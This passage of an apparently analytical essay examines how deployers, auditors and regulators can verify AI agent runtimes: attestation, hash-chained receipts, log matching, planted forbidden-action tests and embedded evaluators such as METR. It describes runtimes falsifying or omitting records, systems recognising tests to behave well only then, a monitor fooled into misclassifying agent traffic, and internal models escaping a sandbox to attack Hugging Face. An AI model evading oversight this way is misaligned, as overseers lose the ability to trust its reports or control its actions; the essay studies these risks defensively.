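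Another approach is to attest behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer fit its authorised job. This is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but actions that the monitor misses can't affect the result.

### Who holds the machine?

All of this relies on the processor's signing key staying secret. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD systems have extracted such keys with inexpensive equipment. Whoever has a key can sign a false report of what software is running. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that the company considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and AMD takes the same position.

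That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who fears hackers and trusts the data centre, but it is a problem for an overseer worried about the vendor, because the vendor may own the machine. Rezabek and colleagues observe that ordinary attestation proves what code is running but not where. They add a second signature from a security chip certified by the cloud provider, which shows that the machine belongs to that provider. A vendor that rents its machines would then need the provider's help to cheat, and they assume that the provider would not risk its reputation by helping. The argument is weaker if the vendor is also the cloud provider. Apple similarly requires at least two independent hardware roots of trust for the most sensitive parts of PCC in Google's data centres.

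Our firm can mostly ignore physical attacks, because a vendor that breaks a hook by accident isn't going to extract signing keys. A regulator that must allow for deliberate fraud has to take such attacks into account.

### Signed receipts and missing receipts

Attestation concerns software, while a *receipt* is a signed record of one action and the decision on it. Errico's specification requires receipts, and many proposed systems link them in a *hash chain*. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row *i* of the log has a hash that also covers the hash of the row before it:

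*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *row*ᵢ)

If someone changes "deny" to "allow" in row 40, that row's hash no longer matches. Recomputing it breaks the link to row 41, so they must recompute every later hash too. Anyone who controls the entire log can do this, so an auditor needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the vendor can't alter it, such as a public transparency log.

Receipts therefore test whether anyone has altered the record since its creation, not whether it was true and complete to begin with. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its design does not attempt completeness. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) offers completeness but assumes that the runtime issues exactly one receipt for every tool call, which is what an overseer of a hosted runtime would want to verify.

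In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's records and made the agent's runtime write false records. In 14 runs the runtime left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a better signature would not have helped. Two possible versions of March illustrate the argument. In the first, the agent sends three emails, all with approval, and the runtime logs all three. In the second, the agent also sends a fourth email without approval, and the runtime leaves it out of the log. The two logs and their signatures are identical. A rule that reads only the log must give the same answer both times, so it can be wrong if it ever confirms that every email had approval. The only safe answer is "undecidable".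 A violation is easier to prove, because a single authenticated email is enough if a complete register of approvals has no entry for it.

The natural remedy is for someone other than the runtime to write the receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) assigns this to the service that receives the agent's request. For the forbidden email, that would be the mail server, whose operator has no reason to hide the vendor's failure. But a log operator can still return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten will pass every cryptographic test. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log, which takes a lot of resources, or by having the services submit receipts to several independent logs.

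### Matching two records

Zhao's worked example is close to our firm's case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log, signed and intact, lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which happened because the gateway recorded only the account. If the firm gives the agent its own mail identity beforehand, it can at least rule out the employee.

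The records in that example are invented, but Dai and colleagues measured how well matching works. They placed a second log outside the runtime, which recorded the runtime's traffic with the model and the processes it started, and compared it with the runtime's own record. An entry missing from the runtime's record suggests an omission, and an entry that appears only there suggests a fabrication. On one set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On another set, where readers had only the runtime's record, the AI reader that best told altered records from unaltered ones noticed 49% of alterations, and panels of human readers noticed 37%.

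The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, left some of the model's proposed tool calls out of its saved records. It had refused the replies containing those calls and recorded neither the replies nor its refusals.

Matching needs ongoing maintenance because each log format needs its own rules about harmless differences. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the comparison wrongly flagged 37, and adding more exemptions cut that number to one. The false alarms could return if a vendor changes its log format.

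More importantly, the researchers ran the sandbox themselves, so they could record everything that passed between the runtime and the model. On a hosted runtime, our firm can match records only for calls that reach a tool outside the vendor's control. For those calls, matching lets us test whether the hook covers every path, the runtime enforces verdicts, and the vendor's log is complete.

### Planting forbidden actions

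An overseer can also test enforcement by having an agent attempt forbidden actions and checking whether they succeed. Suppose the runtime fails to enforce a fraction *q* of forbidden actions. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them reveal at least one failure follows the same formula as for late answers:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of forbidden actions that get through | 30 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
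|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If 300 tests reveal no failure, the overseer can solve (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 to get *q* ≈ 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 tests would have revealed a failure at least 95% of the time. For *n* clean tests, the bound is about 3/*n*. To support a contract that allows one failure in 20,000, the firm would need about 60,000 clean tests, or nearly seven years of testing once an hour.

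The count must include only forbidden calls that the model proposed. If the model declines to write the email, the runtime has nothing to enforce, so the attempt is no evidence about *q*. The tests must also resemble real work. No number of short test commands would have found the Claude Code bug that skipped deny rules for very long commands. Even 300 tests run in one afternoon may miss an outage that night, and an update can make all the results out of date.

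A more serious problem arises if the system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that did this. The software detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

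More tests of the same kind would not have exposed Volkswagen's defeat devices. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that neither the manufacturer's routine tests nor those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) indicated a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen was an extreme case, but the EPA had repeatedly caught manufacturers using such devices since the 1970s.

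The formula shows what recognition does to the bound. If a runtime recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, failures appear in tests at the rate *q*(1 − *r*). After 300 clean tests, the overseer knows only that

*q* ≤ 1% / (1 − *r*)

If the runtime recognises nine tests in ten, the true failure rate could be 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests put no bound on that rate.

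An agent runtime could recognize a test from many clues, such as a test account, a fake customer file or an attempt every hour on the hour. The firm can reduce these clues by planting violations at random times in ordinary supplier conversations. PCC also hides who sent a request by using a relay that another company operates. A hosted agent can't hide the firm's identity this way because it needs the firm's own files and accounts to do its work. Attested public code would help, since a reviewer could search it for a branch that behaves differently under test. Without such code, the firm can compare the mail server's log with the policy service's verdicts during normal work, which is the nearest equivalent of measuring cars on the road.

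### Refusing a runtime and stopping an email

Attestation can prevent actions if the overseer makes access depend on it. Our firm could issue the agent's mail credential only after the runtime has proved that it is running an approved version, just as an iPhone sends nothing to an unlisted server. Withholding the credential, like withholding an encryption key, works whatever bugs the vendor's runtime has. But the firm has to decide based on the software alone, before the agent has proposed anything, so it can refuse the whole runtime but can't allow one email and refuse the next. Once the firm has issued the credential, an undiscovered flaw in the approved version can still leak the customer list.

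Matching logs and planting violations show the firm whether the hook worked only after the fact. If the firm compares the logs every night, the supplier may have had the list for most of a day before the firm finds out. That is soon enough for a mistaken edit to a file with a backup. Detection may also deter a vendor that would otherwise neglect its hook or cheat. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of 2.8 billion dollars in 2017, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, but by then the first of the affected cars had been on the road for years.

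Proof can stop an email only if a system on the email's path checks for the proof and blocks delivery without it. One next step Zhao suggests for the firm in the worked example is to have the mail gateway check for a valid approval before it delivers each message. The gateway, which had been keeping an independent record, would then be an enforcement point that the firm owns.

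## Can outside oversight be credible without the power to block?

Many overseers will never have their own gateway on the email's path. An auditor may visit once a year, a research group may study the vendor's models for a few months, and a regulator may supervise hundreds of companies. Whether they can do useful work without one depends on what others expect of them.

### Preventing, detecting and vouching

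Preventing a violation, detecting it, and assuring outsiders that a rule was followed are separate jobs, and one party can do any of them without the others. A mail server that rejects a forbidden email prevents a leak, while a nightly comparison of logs only detects one. An auditor who tells a firm's customers that no forbidden email got out all year gives them a reason to believe a claim they can't check. A secret filter in the vendor's runtime might stop every forbidden email, but outsiders would have no reason to believe that it did.

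Detection can replace prevention only if someone can discover the problem and respond before the damage is permanent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country would need weeks to make a weapon from it. By contrast, a firm has only seconds to stop an email after it is sent.

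Vouching for a claim is mostly a matter of probability. Suppose the firm's customers think there is an 80% chance that the vendor's hook works. An auditor always passes a working hook, but also passes a faulty one with probability *f*. After a clean report, the chance that the hook works is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*f*)

If the auditor passes half of all faulty hooks, a clean report raises customers' confidence in the hook from 80% to 89%, and if the auditor passes only one in twenty, confidence rises to 99%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the auditor can block emails. But a vendor can raise *f*, the share of faulty hooks that the auditor passes, by choosing what the auditor sees, editing the report or replacing an auditor who objects, so an auditor without the power to block still needs protection from the vendor's influence.

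### The sceptical argument

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as an example, and cited the government supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

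A general version of the argument applies to any overseer without control:

- The overseer sees only what the vendor shows it.
- The overseer cannot stop what it sees.
- The vendor can end the overseer's access.
- Therefore, the overseer's reports give outsiders no good reason to trust the vendor's controls.

An overseer with good access can see more than the vendor shows it, including problems the vendor has overlooked. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agent traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

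That is weaker evidence about problems a vendor deliberately hides. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. So the sceptic's point about access still holds when the vendor is dishonest.

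Even an honest vendor may give outside investigators too little access. In July and August 2026, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators got a fuller set of transcripts after asking for it. But they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

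Outside evaluators cannot block what a company does, but their findings can still change it. In May 2026, METR published a review which found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and wrote that it expected the public version to follow. Anthropic could have refused, though doing so would have done some damage to its reputation. This kind of influence is limited, and it works best on a company that cares what METR's readers think.

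The vendor's ability to end access is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its report. But these objections alone don't show that outside oversight needs the power to block to be credible. Other professions have produced credible reports for decades without controlling what they inspect, and their failures show fairly clearly what that credibility depends on.

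### Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

In June 2020 the audit firm EY refused to approve the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, because it could not confirm that 1.9 billion euros existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY had no power to stop any of Wirecard's payments, but its refusal mattered because lenders and investors relied on a clean audit opinion.

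But EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years before that. The *Financial Times* reported that for three of those years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about the cash Wirecard claimed to hold there. An overseer that checks an agent's behaviour only in the vendor's log makes the same mistake. Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient one, and they call for research into other ways to pay for audits.

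Bank examiners have much stronger backing. Some work permanently inside large US banks. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. The agencies that supervise national banks and insure deposits are funded largely through charges that banks cannot withhold after an unfavourable report. Charnock and colleagues add that certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined.

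The examiners usually keep their findings secret, so the public's trust depends on whether the agency acts on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. They had access and legal powers but did not use those powers in time.

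Nuclear inspectors have less authority but more of their own measuring equipment. The IAEA puts its own seals on containers and its own cameras in plants that others run. In 1992 it analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA's board reported the case to the United Nations Security Council the following year. But accurate measurements are of little use if the inspected party chooses where inspectors may take them. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq visited the places that the government had declared, while it pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

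North Korea also shows that losing access does much less damage to an overseer's credibility if everyone can see it happen. In December 2002 the country removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA could not prevent this, but within days of the expulsion other governments knew they could no longer rely on the agency's assurances.

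An overseer that cannot block actions therefore needs access that the inspected party does not choose, its own measurements, freedom to report, secure funding, and someone who will impose consequences. Auditors, bank examiners and IAEA inspectors each lack at least part of this. Companies pay their auditors, and bank examiners rarely publish their findings. According to Charnock and colleagues, IAEA inspectors are limited to agreed "strategic points", the inspected country may send its own representatives with them, and each inspector needs that country's consent.

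Strength in one part of oversight can partly make up for weakness in another. Bank examiners don't need to publish their findings because their agency can act on them confidentially. Most AI evaluators have no such agency behind them, so redactions damage their credibility more than secrecy damages an examiner's.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable for decisions whose details the company can't publish because some of the information would help competitors or malicious users. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access as nearly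 equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

METR published its most important report on Anthropic three weeks later, on 5 November. It did most of the work before the October announcement, so the report is not a full test of the new arrangement. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, but they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

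METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of a doubling comes from Anthropic's own version of a public index of AI capabilities, which showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An outsider with only Anthropic's index would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of data.

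Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This redaction right was broader than the narrow one in the October announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

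Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to any competitor. That subject probably explains much of the secrecy. In METR's earlier study of four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, almost none of the redacted information was important to the conclusions.

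The redactions soon became an obstacle for a UK House of Commons committee, which asked about the basis for them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. To rely on METR's estimate, the committee has to trust METR's judgement of evidence the committee can't see.

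METR's access revealed information that outsiders could not have found themselves. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly be above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

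METR also disagreed openly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges's doubts about independence call for more caution about METR's reassurance that the risks were low than about its criticism. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A friendly reviewer might have concluded too readily that the risks were low, but would have been tempted to overlook a crossed threshold, so METR's criticism is fairly convincing despite these ties.

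METR's funding is less of a concern. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR discloses that AI companies give it model access and free computing. If a company withdrew these, METR would survive but might not be able to do the same research.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from two evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR's arrangement with Anthropic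 is included for comparison.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its conclusions, with narrow redactions and no veto | Nothing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing |
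| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after possible redactions and delay | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents | A report under its own editorial control, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Nothing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training | Lessons from the work, although the main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Nothing |

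"Nothing" means the published terms give the evaluator no power to halt a training run, a release or an agent's action. Any evaluator can still persuade the company to stop something.

Several researchers think the access falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably deter employees from reporting concerns about management. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over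 time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. But Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This disclosure is a sensible substitute for access that OpenAI does not control, because readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal, but it works only for evidence that the evaluator knows to ask for.

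The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will not learn what it finds. The full findings do at least go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand an answer from management.

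Apollo may not publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if OpenAI won't confirm an employee's warning and Apollo finds no other proof, the public can learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement but not what the employee said.

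OpenAI also wants time to correct problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), a report on the principles the company issued in September. This is normal practice for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when evaluators find that the company has misdescribed its controls, because readers would keep relying on the description in the meantime.

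Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer who wants an independent opinion should rely on Goodfire less than on an evaluator that writes mainly for the public.

The length of these arrangements matters too. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, whereas Anthropic has promised ongoing access. A country that expels nuclear inspectors makes headlines, but people expect a short pilot to end. Transluce and OpenAI intend to agree on a larger assessment in early 2027. If they never do, outsiders might not be able to tell whether OpenAI disliked the first report or its priorities had changed. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports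 at least every quarter, which would make an interruption much easier to notice.

### Regulators that can compel a developer

All of these evaluators depend on permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For such an evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. These powers are separate from the duties the Act places on deployers.

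A provider that refuses access or supplies false information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company that turns over 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. This changes the sceptical argument considerably, because a provider can't end the Commission's access just because it dislikes the findings.

A large fine deters little if nobody is likely to discover the violation. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected cost of even the maximum fine in that example would be 30 million euros, which might be less than the cost of delaying a product. Embedded evaluators could raise that chance, and the Commission could then impose consequences that evaluators cannot. For that to work, the evaluators need permission to pass on their findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved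 concerns to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body when other mechanisms have failed.

The Commission's reach is limited because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. That may exclude some of the internal use that worries evaluators most. US states have begun to fill part of this gap. According to Charnock and colleagues, California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and an Illinois law requires an independent audit each year. The Illinois law would guarantee that some auditor has a role, but a developer could presumably replace an auditor it found too critical.

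Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes legislation that would require the leading developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would give the government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If the law required companies to give evaluators access, Anthropic could no longer revoke it at will, which would remove one of Gyges's main objections.

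Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The concern is reasonable because a rich company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor, and companies that help write the rules may choose ones they already meet. But a power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, and would probably affect it sooner than a small competitor with weaker models. How far the concern applies depends largely on what size of company the rules cover and who appoints the evaluators.

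A government could also use the power to block training runs to punish a company for political reasons, or it could stop useful work because its officials misunderstood the risk. A national law would leave foreign developers free to continue during the waiting period. A power to block would also make good evidence more important, because the agency would have to know when to use it. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had better information than METR's readers and far more power than METR, and still acted too late.

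### Authority over a company and control over an email

None of these powers would stop the email to our firm's supplier. A government that can halt a training run for months doesn't control any system the email passes through, and the leak would happen before an official could review it. The firm's own mail server can stop the email, but it can't show whether the vendor's next model has learned to hide its intentions during tests. So the firm needs control over individual actions, and the regulator needs authority over the company that builds the system.

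A regulator doesn't need its own checkpoint in every agent runtime. With one, it would have to write rules for millions of ordinary decisions and would share the blame whenever a legitimate email failed to send. It would do better to set conditions for the vendor's checkpoint, such as requiring hooks to block an action when they receive no response. The Commission's current powers over general-purpose models may not cover this, because hooks are part of the software around the model.

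Embedded evaluators could help with the same problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators examine the sandboxes, permissions and policy engines that restrict a developer's internal agents, although nobody seems to have tried this yet. An evaluator with similar access to the runtime that customers use could read its code and search its records for tool calls that ran after a "deny". This would cover the vendor's own web searches and file storage, for which the customer has no log to compare, and would complement attestation and planted tests. None of the assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced appears to include customers' hooks.

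Such an evaluator would give the firm, its auditor and its customers much better reason to believe the hook works. But with quarterly reports, a fault that appeared at a random time would go unreported for about six weeks on average. During that time, only a barrier that the firm controls could stop the customer list from leaking.

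## What are the arguments for vendor, deployer and third-party ownership?

A deployer's own checkpoint would protect it when everyone else's checks fail, but the deployer would have to pay for the checkpoint, maintain it and write its rules correctly. The vendor might stop the same email more cheaply, and a security company might do it more competently. The owner's interests can also affect how strictly it enforces a rule.

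### The case for the vendor

The vendor wrote the runtime, so it knows every way an agent can send a message, including through newly added connectors, and can put a check on each one. It can also check searches and files that never leave its own servers, where customers can't add their own checks. When it fixes a fault in a hosted runtime, every customer gets the fix at once.

The vendor also sees far more attacks. Suppose it serves 1,000 companies, and each has a 0.5% chance per month of receiving a particular kind of hidden instruction. One company would see such an attack about once in 17 years, while the vendor would see about five a month and could block the method for customers who hadn't yet been attacked.

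Vendors usually argue for integration and seldom say that they alone should own the checkpoint. Microsoft (2026) told the UK's competition regulator that small businesses and public bodies have "a real and rational preference" for a single trusted supplier. Herbosch (2025) argues more generally, in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, that an agent's developer is usually best placed to reduce the risk, because it chooses the design and safeguards and can spread their cost over all customers through the price. Herbosch is writing about who should pay for harm, not who should run the checkpoint, but it would be odd to make a vendor pay for failures it has no means of preventing.

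One objection to vendor ownership is that the vendor benefits from keeping refusals low, since customers notice refusals more than missed checks. If the vendor charges by use, it may also earn less when a task is halted. The vendor can reply that a publicised leak would cost it more than many failed tasks. That is probably true of a leak at a large bank, but much less true of a leak of our firm's customer list, because it may never become public and the firm may blame its own employee.

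The vendor would also judge its own product and decide what counts as a fault in it. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a security company complains about how vendors responded when its researchers reported flaws in several AI tools. The vendors told them "almost universally" that the problem wasn't theirs, because hidden instructions and browser weaknesses fell outside their security programmes. This is one company's account, and it names no vendor. In the vendors' defence, Anthropic and OpenAI document many of the gaps in their own hooks, and outside auditors could test for others if the vendors gave them access.

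Finally, a fault in the vendor's check affects every customer, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Vendors can answer that they release updates in stages. This works well for crashes, which are hard to miss, but a check that silently lets through emails it should block may reach every customer without anyone noticing the fault.

Suppose the vendor owns the only checkpoint and accidentally breaks it. An engineer renames a field in an update, and the check on attachments has nothing to inspect. The customer list goes out, and our firm probably hears about it from the supplier. Once the vendor knows, it can repair the check for everyone in an afternoon.

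Suppose the vendor's interests conflict with the firm's. The vendor finds that its attachment check makes 3% of email tasks fail and that customers complain. It narrows the check to files with a confidentiality label and accurately announces fewer false alarms. The firm never labelled its customer list, so the check no longer stops the email with the list attached. Only the vendor has the data to estimate how many other customers leaked files in the same way.

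### When the vendor also sells the security tool

The conflict gets worse if the vendor also sells a product that competes with other companies' products to use its hook. Copilot Studio can send its tool calls to Microsoft Defender or to a rival's service. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which extends its security controls to agents. So Microsoft writes the hook and sets the time limit for answers, and it competes with the companies that rely on both. It could give Defender extra fields or more time to answer, though none of this shows that it does.

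Price may matter more than the interface. The consultancy Bain observes that the major platforms now bundle identity, gateways and monitoring. If our firm already pays for Defender as part of a package, using it costs nothing extra, but we would have to justify the full price of a rival product even if it had the same hook.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating this kind of advantage in business software generally. In October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose tailored rules on the company. The status would not mean Microsoft had broken any rule. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* covers Defender, the identity product Entra, and Copilot features in Microsoft's office programs. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that possible remedies concern software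 bundles, rivals' ability to connect their products, and customers' freedom to choose other AI tools. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026).

Microsoft disputes the case for intervention. Its June submission named CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks as significant competitors in security. It also cited Darktrace, a British security company, whose product it said blocks 25% more threats when combined with Microsoft's than either does alone. These companies' success shows that customers do buy from rivals, but they built their businesses mainly on protecting computers and networks, not on agent hooks.

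More importantly for hooks, Microsoft also says that other companies' AI apps and agents can connect through the same extension points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses. This resembles the duty of parity it accepted for Windows in 2009, but here Microsoft is describing its practice, not making a binding commitment.

Salesforce is in a similar position, since it sells a runtime called Agentforce and its subsidiary MuleSoft sells a layer for governing agents on Agentforce and on rival runtimes. MuleSoft argues, sensibly, that governance should not depend on the runtime that executes the agent, though here the same group sells both. Futurum Group's *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane*, published while part of the product was in beta, calls the multi-vendor claim "aspirational" until Salesforce demonstrates equal enforcement.

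A vendor can also profit from enforcing too much. If it sells a mail connector, it could stop agents from using a competitor's and give security as the reason. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act for users on other companies' platforms, calls this "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement" and would hold platforms responsible both for doing it and for failing to log their reasons for refusals. A competition authority could use such logs to check whether a vendor applies the same rule to its own tools.

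### The case for the deployer

The deployer has the most direct reason to stop the email, because it bears most of the loss. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), EU law binds the deployer to what its agent does within the scope the deployer configured. Vendors' contracts also usually leave the deployer with most of the cost.

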